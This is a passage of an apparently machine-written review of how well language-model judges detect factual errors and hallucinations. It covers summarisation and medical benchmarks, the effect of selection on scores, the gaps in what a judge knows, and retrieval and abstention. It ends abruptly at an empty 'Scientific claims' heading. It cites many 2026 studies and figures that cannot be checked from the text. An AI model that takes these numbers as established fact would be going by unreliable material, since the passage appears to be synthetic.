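Balanced accuracy understates this change. Half of the score comes from the accurate summaries, which were presumably the same for every group, so GPT-4's gain of 13.3 points means it caught about 27 more of every 100 faulty summaries. These scores imply that it caught at least 88% of the faulty summaries with four types of edit, and between 62% and 73% of those with one type, depending on how many accurate summaries it accepted.

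The decline is real, but it partly reflects the number of errors in each summary, since four changes give a judge more chances to notice one. The type of edit also mattered. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on summaries with an added negation, 87.0% on those with an added fact, and only 81% to 82% on those with an antonym or an altered entity.

These scores are more than three years old, and later work has mostly moved to other benchmarks. *SummExecEdit* (2024), a successor built from more tightly specified edits, reports 73% for its best detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Explaining the error was harder than detecting it, and the best joint score for both was 0.49, from Claude 3 Opus.

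### Errors that fool one, two or three models

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) graded errors by how many models they fooled. It used 10,000 questions about medical research, each with a correct answer and a background passage. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a false answer to each question, within 10% of the length of the correct one, which removes the length cue that made HaluEval so easy. Three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B) then saw both answers together, without the background, and judged which was more accurate. A false answer counts as hard if it fooled all three models, medium if it fooled two, and easy if it fooled one. If repeated attempts fooled none of them, the researchers kept the false answer most similar to the true one and labelled it easy.

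In the main test, judges checked answers with and without the background passage. The table shows F1 scores for GPT-4o, which wasn't one of the three models. The shares of errors caught are estimates based on the assumptions that half of the answers are false and that GPT-4o's false-alarm rate is the same in every tier. That rate, estimated from its overall scores, is about 29% without the passage and 12% with it.

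| Tier | F1, no passage | Errors caught | F1, with passage | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.844 | 94% | 0.947 | about 100% |
| Medium | 0.758 | 79% | 0.880 | 88% |
| Hard | 0.625 | 59% | 0.811 | 76% |

Giving the judge the passage therefore shrinks the drop from about 35 points to 24. Many of the hard errors seem to be hard mainly because the judge doesn't know the facts, and the errors themselves may not be subtle.

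The definition of the tiers also adds to the drop. Without the passage, the three models that sorted the answers lost 0.33 to 0.35 in F1 from the easy tier to the hard one. GPT-4o lost 0.22, and two models closer in size to the three, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, lost 0.31 and 0.29. With the passage, the three models lost 0.15 to 0.16, about the same as the others. This pattern would be expected if the tiers partly reflect gaps in those three models' knowledge. But models that had no part in the sorting also did much worse on the hard tier, so the gaps are widely shared.

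Pandit and colleagues then tested whether errors that are harder to detect are closer in meaning to the truth. They generated 50 false answers per question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and measured how similar each group was to the correct answer. Groups that fooled the models had an average cosine similarity of 0.715 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.696 for groups that didn't. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.004) but tiny, so closeness in meaning, measured this way, can explain only a little of what makes an error hard to detect. Answers within a group tended to either all fool the models or all fail to, which suggests that their content mattered more than their wording.

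Some of the "hallucinations" in MedHallu are not false. About 76% of the benchmark's hallucinations are classed as misinterpretation of the question. The example for this category asks whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the answer given is that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function, which is true but doesn't answer the question. Qwen2.5 7B did worst on incomplete information, detecting 54% of these cases, compared with 77% of fabricated evidence. The example of incomplete information is that penicillin treats strep throat because it "kills bacteria". A judge that accepts this answer has missed an omission, but arguably not a factual error.

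### Which types of error judges miss

*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared types of error more directly. The researchers had language models write summaries, usually 100 to 200 words long, of news and encyclopedia articles and check each sentence against the source. They then used other prompts to insert one error of a chosen type. After filtering, the test set has 267 faulty summaries and 252 without a planted error.

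The table gives a shortened example of each error type. The three scores are the share of summaries for which a judge, after seeing one worked example, named the right type of error or correctly answered "no error". The last column shows how often GPT-4o found nothing wrong with a faulty summary.

| Type of error | Example (source → summary) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Missed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
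| Predicate: wrong action or relation | Film revenue should reach $9 billion → it reached $9 billion | 85% | 86% | 64% | 3 of 85 |
| Entity: wrong person or thing | Her last role was in *My Fair Lady* → in *Bless This House* | 62% | 76% | 62% | 3 of 21 |
| Circumstance: wrong time, place or number | 10 students and 2 teachers died → 2 students and 10 teachers | 45% | 41% | 52% | 0 of 29 |
| Co-reference: words point to the wrong person or thing | A prosecutor declined to comment → the newspaper did | 75% | 56% | 45% | 4 of 64 |
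| Discourse link: wrong order or cause | A strike ended, then Disney announced delays → the delays came first | 0% | 3% | 13% | 18 of 30 |
| Extrinsic: added detail | Nicholas → Nicholas, a renowned swordsman | 95% | 68% | 47% | 0 of 38 |
| No error | – | 92% | 81% | 41% | – |

The scores are very uneven, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the judge missed the error. GPT-4o named the right type for fewer than half of the circumstance errors and usually mislabeled the rest as predicate errors, but it never labeled one of those summaries error-free. When the judge only has to decide whether a summary contains an error, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy is 90.0%, compared with 68.4% for MiniCheck-7B.

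Reversed links are the exception. GPT-4o accepted 18 of the 30 summaries that contained one, DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 15, and OpenAI's o3 accepted 11. Judges probably miss these errors because both halves of the sentence are true. The strike did end and Disney did announce delays, so a judge that looks up each event separately will find support for both. With only 30 examples, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's miss rate is about 42% to 75%, but even the low end is far above its miss rate for most other error types.

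The scores for naming errors also depend on which model inserted them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the errors in the main test set. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote them instead, GPT-4o's score fell from 45% to 7% on circumstance errors and from 62% to 33% on entity errors. GPT-4o scored zero on reversed links in both cases.

Bai and colleagues trained two eight-billion-parameter checkers on errors made in the same way as those in the main test set. The checkers named the correct error type for 87% to 89% of the reversed links. They did so for at most 17% on FRANK, a set of natural errors in news summaries that people had labelled with nearly the same types. FRANK's summaries often contain several errors, so this score understates the checkers' ability, but the 70-point gap suggests that they had mostly learned what the planted reversals look like.

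Reversed links are also the clearest evidence here on how the inference needed to expose an error affects detection. Nobody seems to have tested judges on the same claim with one, two and three steps of reasoning between it and the evidence. MiniCheck-7B scores much lower on tables and on claims drawn from several articles, which is consistent with more steps making checking harder, but those tests also differ in their topics and documents.

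### How selection pushes good judges towards chance

If two judges are equally accurate on a set of claims with two possible verdicts, both will score 50% on a benchmark that keeps only the claims on which they disagree. Exactly one judge is right about each of those claims, and because both made the same number of errors overall, each is right about half of them. The result is the same whether both judges were right about 90% or 99% of an original 1,000 claims.

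If A has accuracy *p*, B has accuracy *q*, and their errors are independent, A's score on the disputed claims is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}$$

When one judge is right 95% of the time and another 85%, the better judge is right on 77% of the claims they disagree about and the weaker one on 23%, which is far worse than guessing.

A third judge, C, not used in the selection, also scores lower if all judges find the same claims difficult. Suppose 800 of the claims are plain and 200 are tricky, and each judge is correct on 98% of the plain claims and 58% of the tricky ones, with independent errors within each group.

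| | Plain | Tricky | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claims | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy of each judge | 98% | 58% | 90% |
| Claims on which A and B disagree | 31 | 97 | 129 |
| Score of A and of B on those | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Score of C on those | 98% | 58% | 68% |

C's score drops from 90% to 68% because the selection raised the share of tricky claims from 20% to about 76%, not because the claims became more subtle or the judges became worse. A judge that scores 68% on such a benchmark could therefore still do well in ordinary use.

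Selection can also concentrate wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the 1,000 labels are wrong at random, and a researcher keeps only the claims on which three judges like these all contradict the label. The researcher would keep about 14 correctly labelled claims that all three judges got wrong and about 40 mislabelled claims that all three got right. Nearly three-quarters of this "hard" set would be mislabelled.

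MedHallu's hard tier probably has far fewer mislabeled answers than this, because its three sorting models were weaker and were not given the passage, so they were much more likely to miss real errors. MedHallu also discarded false answers that a separate model classified as equivalent to the true one. Mislabeling is still a danger, since most of the disputed labels that Seo and colleagues audited were wrong or ambiguous.

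### FaithBench

*FaithBench* (2024) is the best-known benchmark built from disagreements between detectors. It covers 75 articles, each summarized by ten language models. The researchers picked the articles whose summaries detectors disagreed about most. The detectors included GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and HHEM-2.1-Open, a version of the model behind Vectara's leaderboard.

Annotators gave each summary one of four grades:

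- An *unwanted* hallucination contradicts the article or adds something without support.
- A *benign* one adds something that is missing from the article but supported by general knowledge.
- A *questionable* one could be classified either way.
- A *consistent* summary has no hallucination.

For the original scores, the researchers counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated and the other two grades as acceptable. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%, followed by GPT-4o with 56.3%. GPT-3.5 scored 44.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This can happen to a weaker judge when test examples are chosen because it disagreed with stronger judges on them.

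*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports later scores on the same summaries, excluding those labeled benign or questionable. GPT-4o scored 62.5% with nearly the same prompt as before, so the exclusion alone seems to add about six points. OpenAI's o3-mini, using a different prompt, had the best score without examples in the prompt, at 68.8%. With that same prompt, it scored 82.1% on AggreFact summaries, 79.8% on RAGTruth summaries and 69.2% on meeting summaries from TofuEval.

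The researchers acknowledge that the detectors used to pick the articles may score lower on FaithBench as a result. HHEM-2.1-Open's results suggest how large the effect could be. It scored 52.6% when it read whole summaries, but 66.7% when another model first split the summaries into separate claims. On the three other datasets, splitting lowered its average score by about three points. The selected articles had caused trouble for detectors reading whole summaries, so splitting the summaries may have avoided some of that trouble. This can't be the full explanation, because splitting also helped small detectors that had no part in the selection, though usually by less.

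The same researchers got much better results from FaithJudge. With nine annotated summaries of the same article as examples, o3-mini's score rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. Its verdicts also followed the annotators' grades, including the two left out of the score:

| Annotators' grade | Summaries | Flagged by o3-mini with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 81% |
| Questionable | 67 | 57% |
| Benign | 84 | 40% |
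| Consistent | 203 | 13% |

Random labels would not produce this pattern, so FaithBench's grades contain information that a good judge can use. The examples may have helped by showing the judge how strict the annotators were, or by pointing to the parts of each article that models tend to get wrong.

FaithBench is useful for finding weaknesses in detectors, but a score of 58% on it doesn't mean that judges miss 42% of subtle errors in general, or that detection falls to 58% as errors become more subtle. SummEdits and MedHallu are better evidence of a decline because each compares the same judge on easier and harder errors from one source of data, though MedHallu's tiers also result partly from selection.

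### Studies that change only the error

An ideal test would insert errors of increasing subtlety into the same text, keep its topic and length fixed, and have people confirm how subtle each error is. Few studies come close to this. HaluCheck, the large benchmark of altered passages, sorts its changes into obvious, moderate and subtle. Bai and colleagues inserted different types of error into the same summaries, but filtering left unequal numbers of each type.

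Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) also kept the surrounding text fixed in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took medical answers written by o3 and had another model insert a single error of one of 13 types. A grader then scored both versions with a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should or shouldn't contain. On the benchmark HealthBench, the most common result was a tie. The original had only a 0.599 chance of scoring higher, counting ties as half, and it won most of the comparisons for just three of the 13 error types.

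These figures show that a grader can miss a small error when its checklist doesn't mention the altered fact. They don't show what a good fact-checking prompt would achieve, because a rubric grader has a different job from a judge that looks for any factual error. Farrow and colleagues found that the checklist's content also mattered on MedHallu's hard tier. Detailed checklists, written with access to the background passages, separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.792. Without the items that check specific facts, the AUROC fell to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

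### More false alarms from stricter judges

A judge has to raise more false alarms to catch subtle errors than to catch the same share of obvious ones. Suppose a judge's suspicion scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for correct claims, 1 for subtle errors and 3 for obvious errors. With a cut-off of 1.5, the judge catches 93% of the obvious errors and 31% of the subtle ones, and wrongly flags 7% of the correct claims. To catch 80% of the subtle errors, it has to lower the cut-off to about 0.16, which raises the share of correct claims it wrongly flags to 44%. The lower cut-off catches few additional obvious errors, since the judge was already catching most of them.

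GPT-5's results in *InFi-Check* may be an example of such strictness. It answered "no error" for only 41% of the summaries without a planted error, even though it had the highest average score of the models Bai and colleagues tested on six ordinary fact-checking datasets. Some of its objections may be right, since people who rechecked a sample of the test set found real errors in two of the 20 supposedly clean summaries. But if that sample is typical, only about 10% of the supposedly clean summaries contain errors, far too few to account for most of GPT-5's objections.

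*C2-Faith* (2026) found a similar trade-off when three judges checked chains of reasoning, some of which the researchers had altered. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most altered chains (94.7%), but it also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered ones, compared with 10.4% for another judge. It identified the exact faulty step in only 55.8% of cases, compared with 68.0% for o4-mini. The researchers recommend subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, which gives the same ranking as balanced accuracy. On that measure o4-mini came first, although it detected slightly fewer of the altered chains (92.0%) than DeepSeek-V3.1.

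Changing only the prompt can make a judge much stricter. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5 mini made 32 false positives and 24 false negatives with one prompt. With a stricter prompt on the same items, it made 117 false positives and 2 false negatives. The stricter prompt eliminated nearly all the false negatives but more than doubled the total number of mistakes, from 56 to 119.

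Giving the judge access to outside evidence doesn't necessarily avoid this trade-off. Farrow and colleagues used web search to check each claim in 380 pairs of medical answers that had tied under the rubric. The search-based check flagged the planted error in about 78% of the altered answers, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the originals. Nobody had verified that the originals were free of errors, so it isn't clear how many of those flags were false alarms.

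## What can a judge detect without a source document?

A judge with no source document can catch errors about things it knows and errors visible in the text, such as bad arithmetic. It can't reliably reject a plausible falsehood about something it doesn't know. In a late-2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, working without a source, had a balanced accuracy of about 82% on factual errors, but only 67% to 68% on the test's natural errors. Judges also do much worse on questions they get wrong themselves. A correct reference answer removes most of that weakness, and a web search can also help if it finds the right page.

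### The limit set by what the judge knows

Suppose a judge knows a share *k* of the facts it has to check, judges claims about those perfectly, and guesses on the rest. Half of its guesses will be right, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=k+\frac{1-k}{2}=\frac{1+k}{2}$$

A judge that knows 60% of the facts would score 80%.

The judge doesn't have to guess at random. It could accept every claim it doesn't recognise, or reject them all. If it accepts a share *g* of them, it accepts *k* + (1 − *k*)*g* of the true claims and catches *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *g*) of the false ones. The average of the two is still (1 + *k*)/2. For *k* = 0.6:

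| What the judge does with unknown claims | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all | 60% | 0% | 80% |
| Accepts half | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Rejects all | 100% | 40% | 80% |

This fits the test of fake references by Kim and colleagues, in which GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same balanced accuracy but made very different errors. In the model, *k* is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 42.6% for both judges. GPT-5.1 would then have flagged about 72% of the references it didn't know, and Gemini about 9%.

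Real judges often have only partial knowledge. A judge may be unable to give the year a bridge opened but still be able to rule out 1650, so its score depends on how far the false claims are from the truth. Partial knowledge helps least with plausible falsehoods, such as a date that is off by two years.

A judge can also be confidently wrong. Suppose it has a false belief about a share *w* of the facts. It will reject true claims about those facts, but it will accept a false claim only if the claim matches its own mistake. If that happens for a share *s* of the false claims about those facts, then

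$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1+k-ws}{2}$$

With *k* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.2, the judge scores 80% if the model it is checking never makes the same mistakes, and 70% if it always does. So a false belief lowers the judge's score more than ignorance does only when that model shares the belief.

A judge is likely to share mistakes with the model it checks, because language models learn from much of the same text. In an example from Li and colleagues, ChatGPT gives 4 July 1776 as the date the US Declaration of Independence was signed. Most delegates signed on 2 August, but a judge trained on popular accounts could easily accept the claim. Judges also share errors with each other. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated the decision model Jev's wrong verdicts on medical answers from HealthBench 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% expected if their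 errors were independent.

With little to check an answer against, a judge may also be swayed by how the answer reads. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts without a reference. The ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, which the researchers attributed to most responses looking strong in isolation. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and likewise conclude in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* that judges can overrate answers in this setting.

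The evidence on particular style cues is less settled. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik tested whether judges mark down answers that sound unsure, using 5,120 short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and a mix of Hindi and English. A small pilot suggested a large penalty for hedging, but the penalty largely disappeared after they repaired the templates that produced the answers.

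### Current scores on factual errors

Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of factual error without a source. A contradicted fact conflicts with reliable information, such as a statement that 19 EU countries use the euro. (The number rose to 20 in January 2023 and 21 in January 2026, so a judge's knowledge can be out of date.) A fabricated fact is invented, unverifiable or exaggerated. One response names the nonexistent "chromoflare device" as one of the three most important inventions of the 20th century.

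The errors come from two datasets. FAVABench has natural errors that people marked in responses from ChatGPT and Llama models. For HADTest, GPT-4o planted a single error in each faulty response, and two annotators checked the result. GPT-6 Sol did much better on the planted errors:

| Error and dataset | Errors caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted, FAVABench (natural) | 83% | 48% | 67.3% |
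| Contradicted, HADTest (synthetic) | 72% | 12% | 80.4% |
| Fabricated, FAVABench (natural) | 59% | 22% | 68.4% |
| Fabricated, HADTest (synthetic) | 92% | 7% | 92.6% |

The pooled scores are 81.6% for contradicted facts and about 82% for fabricated ones. The pooled score for contradicted facts is higher than the score on either dataset because 65% of the contradicted facts come from FAVABench, where GPT-6 Sol flags many responses, and 88% of the clean responses come from HADTest, where it flags few. Pooling therefore raises the score by counting a difference between the datasets as the judge's ability to detect errors. The plain average of the two datasets' scores for contradicted facts is 73.9%.

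Whether fabricated facts are easier to detect than contradicted ones also depends on the dataset. All six judges that Liu and colleagues tested scored 12 to 18 points higher on fabricated facts in HADTest, but there was no consistent gap on FAVABench. This may be partly because the two datasets define fabricated facts differently. In HADTest, they are invented entities or false attributions, and a judge can reject an invented device because it is unfamiliar. FAVABench's category also includes unverifiable and subjective statements, which are harder to classify.

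In the simple model, a score of 67% would mean that GPT-6 Sol has learned only about a third of the facts, which seems far too low for a frontier model. The score is probably low partly because the judge gives one verdict on a whole response, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of claims. Some flagged responses may also contain real errors that the annotators missed.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM–Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) presents AuthenHallu, a benchmark of 400 real conversations between people and chatbots from April to August 2023. Each conversation has two exchanges, and annotators found errors in 251 of the 800 exchanges (31.4%). The share was 60% for questions about maths and numbers.

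Six open models judged the exchanges from memory. The table shows four of them, with balanced accuracies calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Errors caught | Flags that are right | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 65% | 63% | 0.64 | 74% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 54% | 0.62 | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% | 57% | 0.51 | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 62% | 0.38 | 60% |

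A judge that flagged every exchange would get an F1 of 0.48, better than Mistral's. Majority votes among three or five of the models did no better than Qwen-3-32B alone. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the models making the same errors.

None of these is a frontier judge, and the benchmark tests more than knowledge. Of the 251 errors, 157 conflict with facts about the world. Another 85 don't fit the user's request, as when someone asks how to make amphetamines and the chatbot describes the drug instead. A judge looking for false statements would pass that answer. A judge can detect other errors without outside knowledge. For example, one response to a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball concludes that the bat costs minus 50 cents.

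The labels are also uncertain. The three annotators reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.59 on the first half of the conversations, which is only moderate agreement, and one of them labelled the second half alone.

### The same judge with and without a reference

If missing knowledge is the main problem, giving the judge the correct answer should help most on questions it can't answer itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked each answer correct or incorrect.

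Five of the models then acted as judges. In one test, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. It did this with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference. The table gives the judge's agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. The simple model predicts a kappa of 1 on questions the judge answered correctly and 0 on the others.

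| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, human reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, own answer | Answered wrongly, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
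| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Every judge did much worse on the questions it had answered wrongly. Missing knowledge must be the main cause, rather than those questions being harder to judge, because giving GPT-4o and Llama the human reference closed most of the gap. A judge usually did even worse when it consulted its own wrong answer.

When judges graded one answer at a time without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the rest. With the human reference, its kappa was 0.59 on the first group and 0.81 on the second. Kappa depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers, which can differ between the two groups. The paired test avoids this problem because every pair has one correct and one incorrect answer.

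A model can write the reference, as long as it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges reached an overall kappa of 0.61 with its verified answers as references, compared with 0.69 with human references and 0.46 with none. With references that people had edited to be subtly wrong, kappa fell to 0.21. Incorrect references are a practical risk, since 15 of the 40 GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplied as references were wrong or badly reasoned.

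Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges passed more incorrect answers when they had written those answers themselves, especially without a human reference. This is the most direct case of the shared-mistake problem, since the same model writes and judges the answer.

A small set of human labels can correct some of a judge's bias when the judge is used to score a model rather than to check one answer. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This is usually the case when a developer uses an older model to judge its newest one.

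Other experiments supply evidence instead of an answer, with uneven gains:

- HaluEval's test with facts from Wikipedia raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 14 points on question answering, but only from 72.4% to 73.8% on dialogue. On general requests it rose from 86.2% to 90.7%, though the paper gives a different starting score, 79.4%, in its main results.
- *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) had models judge claims from memory and then with the correct evidence. All beat chance from memory. Evidence added up to 20 points of accuracy on the FEVEROUS dataset but much less on HOVER, whose claims combine facts from several articles.
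- Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact. Without the documents, they had balanced accuracies of 56.5% to 58.7%, and with them 77.5% to 79.5%. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, yet the best one without documents was far behind the worst one with them.

The last result is weak evidence of what the judges know, because even a knowledgeable judge can't tell what is missing from a document it hasn't seen. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples from RAGTruth, an assistant says that its sources don't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the sources, it found a price range in the first passage.

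A reference answer can't fully replace a source, because it may cover only some of the acceptable answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges given only a reference mark down correct answers that the reference omits. The same problem occurs with summaries. When Kumar and colleagues placed a correct reference summary beside the original article, 82% of the precision that the article had added was lost. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

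### Finding the evidence by search

In ordinary use, nobody has prepared a reference, so the judge needs software that looks for evidence. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, name FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) as examples of the usual method. It works as follows:

1. A model splits the response into atomic facts.
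2. The software searches for text relevant to each fact, in Wikipedia for FActScore and on the web for SAFE.
3. A judge decides whether the retrieved text supports the fact.
4. The software combines the verdicts, for example into the share of facts that have support.

The search helps because judges are better at checking a claim against a document than at assessing it without one. For the claim about the Declaration of Independence, Li and colleagues retrieved Wikipedia text that gives 2 August as the main date of the signing, so a judge only has to compare that date with the one in the claim.

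Systems from 2026 keep the same basic steps. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) checks scientific claims by giving a small open model the five most relevant sentences retrieved, each with a relevance score. The prompt tells the model to ignore outside knowledge and to watch for numbers, units, experimental conditions and words such as "approximately". The model can answer "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence".

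A few relevant sentences from a source can be enough for a judge to detect errors. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given the most relevant 11% of a source still caught 98% of the errors it caught with the whole source. Hiding the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only 2 to 5 points. Retrieving a plausible but wrong document of the same length did more harm, raising false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

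What the judge does when a search fails matters too. Suppose a search finds decisive evidence for 70% of claims, and the judge has a balanced accuracy of 90% on those. If it falls back on its memory for the rest, with *k* = 0.6, its overall balanced accuracy is

$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.8=87\%$$

If it instead rejects every claim for which the search finds nothing, its balanced accuracy on those claims is 50%, and the total falls to 78%, slightly below the 80% it would score without searching. A rule like this may partly explain why the search-based check by Farrow and colleagues flagged so many of the unaltered medical answers.

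Sources can also conflict. Many popular accounts wrongly say that the Declaration was signed on 4 July. If a judge accepts any claim that at least one retrieved page supports, it will pass this mistake when it retrieves one of those accounts, which is more likely the more pages it retrieves. If it requires all the pages to agree, a single bad page can make it reject a true claim. Lee and colleagues found that many judges also rely on their own knowledge when a reference contradicts it, and report that common changes to the prompt don't fix the problem.

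Retrieval also adds a delay, which Vazhentsev and colleagues put at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim. Even a short biography can contain dozens of facts, each of which needs its own search. Running the searches in parallel reduces the delay but not the number of searches. GPT-6 Sol, judging from memory, took under two seconds on average to judge a whole response.

Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore propose making better use of the information already stored in a model. Their method, INTRA, trains a small classifier on the model's internal states as the model processes a claim. Across nine datasets and three models, methods of this kind often beat methods based on the model's output probabilities. This suggests that internal states may contain information about a claim's truth that output probabilities don't capture, although a classifier can't recover facts the model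 never learned.

### Letting the judge answer "not sure"

A judge that can't settle a claim could leave it to a person or a search. With *k* = 0.6, the ideal judge from the simple model would give a verdict on 60% of claims, all correct, and abstain on the other 40%. Many benchmarks don't allow judges to abstain, and those that do may not reward it.

HaluCheck, for instance, gives half a point for "uncertain". The ideal judge would score 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 80% whether it abstained or guessed on what it doesn't know. Abstaining can never raise the expected score under this rule, because the likelier of the two possible verdicts is right at least half the time.

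A benchmark can reward caution by making errors more expensive. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, "not sure" earns 0, and a wrong verdict costs *c* points. If *p* is the chance that the judge's verdict is right, giving a verdict is worthwhile only when

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With *c* = 4, the judge should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. The ideal judge averages 0.6 points per claim if it abstains on what it doesn't know, and 0 if it guesses. The right value of *c* depends on how much damage a wrong verdict does compared with the resources a further check requires.

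Letting a judge abstain when it is unsure only helps if its confidence reflects its accuracy. GPT-6 Sol would rarely abstain when it should, because it gave most of its wrong verdicts with at least 90% confidence. Decision models do somewhat better. Averaged over the five that Liu and colleagues tested, a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one about 70% of the time on contradicted facts and 75% on fabricated ones. Chance would be 50%.

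Even with a search, some claims stay unsettled, and how a benchmark counts them can determine the result. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three families of models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected web sources. In a random sample, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted about 1%, and was insufficient to settle 30.5%. The error rate is about 1.6% if the unsettled claims are left out and 31.6% if they all count as errors. The unsettled claims probably include both obscure truths and plausible inventions, but the evidence can't separate them. Liu and colleagues' definition of a fabricated fact includes concrete claims that reliable sources can't substantiate, so it would classify many of these claims as errors.

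Human annotators face the same difficulty. Krumdick and colleagues let their annotators choose "Not Sure", and 14% of the answers ended with no consensus or a consensus of "Not Sure". The researchers removed those answers before testing the judges, as many benchmarks do with unclear cases. This makes the scores easier to interpret but excludes many of the cases in which a judge would be right to abstain.

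## Do detection scores carry over to medicine, law and science?

Detection scores don't carry over reliably to medicine, law and science. Two small fact-checkers that score within a point of each other on LLM-AggreFact are almost 15 points apart on scientific claims, where the weaker one does no better than guessing. Frontier judges catch nearly every legal citation to the wrong case, but in court opinions they miss 39% to 63% of citations to the wrong page of the right case. On clinical notes, one judge agreed with clinicians almost as much as clinicians agreed with each other. Scores are hard to compare across fields partly because benchmarks have different rules about what counts as support. Hardly anyone has tested the same judge on general and specialist text with the same kinds of error, so the effect of the subject alone remains uncertain.

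### Three ways for a general checker to go wrong

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), from the company Augnito, includes a conversation in which a patient says he takes Zestril and used to smoke "for about fifteen years". A model's clinical note on the conversation lists lisinopril and a "15 pack-year history". Lisinopril is the generic name for Zestril, so the drug is correct, but a judge that accepts only what the transcript states will reject that entry. The smoking figure is unsupported, because a pack-year means a pack a day for a year and nobody mentioned how much the patient smoked. A judge could easily miss this because "fifteen years" in the transcript seems to match "15" in the note.

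*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) describes a court opinion that upholds a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The claim to be checked describes an appeal about "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The section covers that offense, and AI judges often accepted the claim. The benchmark counts this as an error because the opinion never uses those words.

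A checker that relies on matching wording can misjudge claims about research papers. For example, a fictional abstract reports that a drug lowered fasting glucose in mice from 9.0 to 7.2 mmol/L. This supports the claim that the animals' glucose fell by about 32 mg/dL, because 1 mmol/L of glucose is 18 mg/dL, but the checker will reject the claim because neither the number nor the unit appears in the abstract. It will accept the claim that the drug lowers patients' glucose from 9.0 to 7.2 mmol/L because both numbers match, even though the study was in mice.

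The first two cases involve the same kind of inference, from a technical name to its meaning. Augnito's researchers want the AI judge to make that inference, while Demir and Canbaz want it not to. Both rules are defensible, since a clinical note is supposed to translate what the patient said, and a lawyer cites an opinion for what the court wrote. But a judge that applies the same rule to both benchmarks will lose points on one of them, even if its medical and legal knowledge is good.

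### Scientific claims

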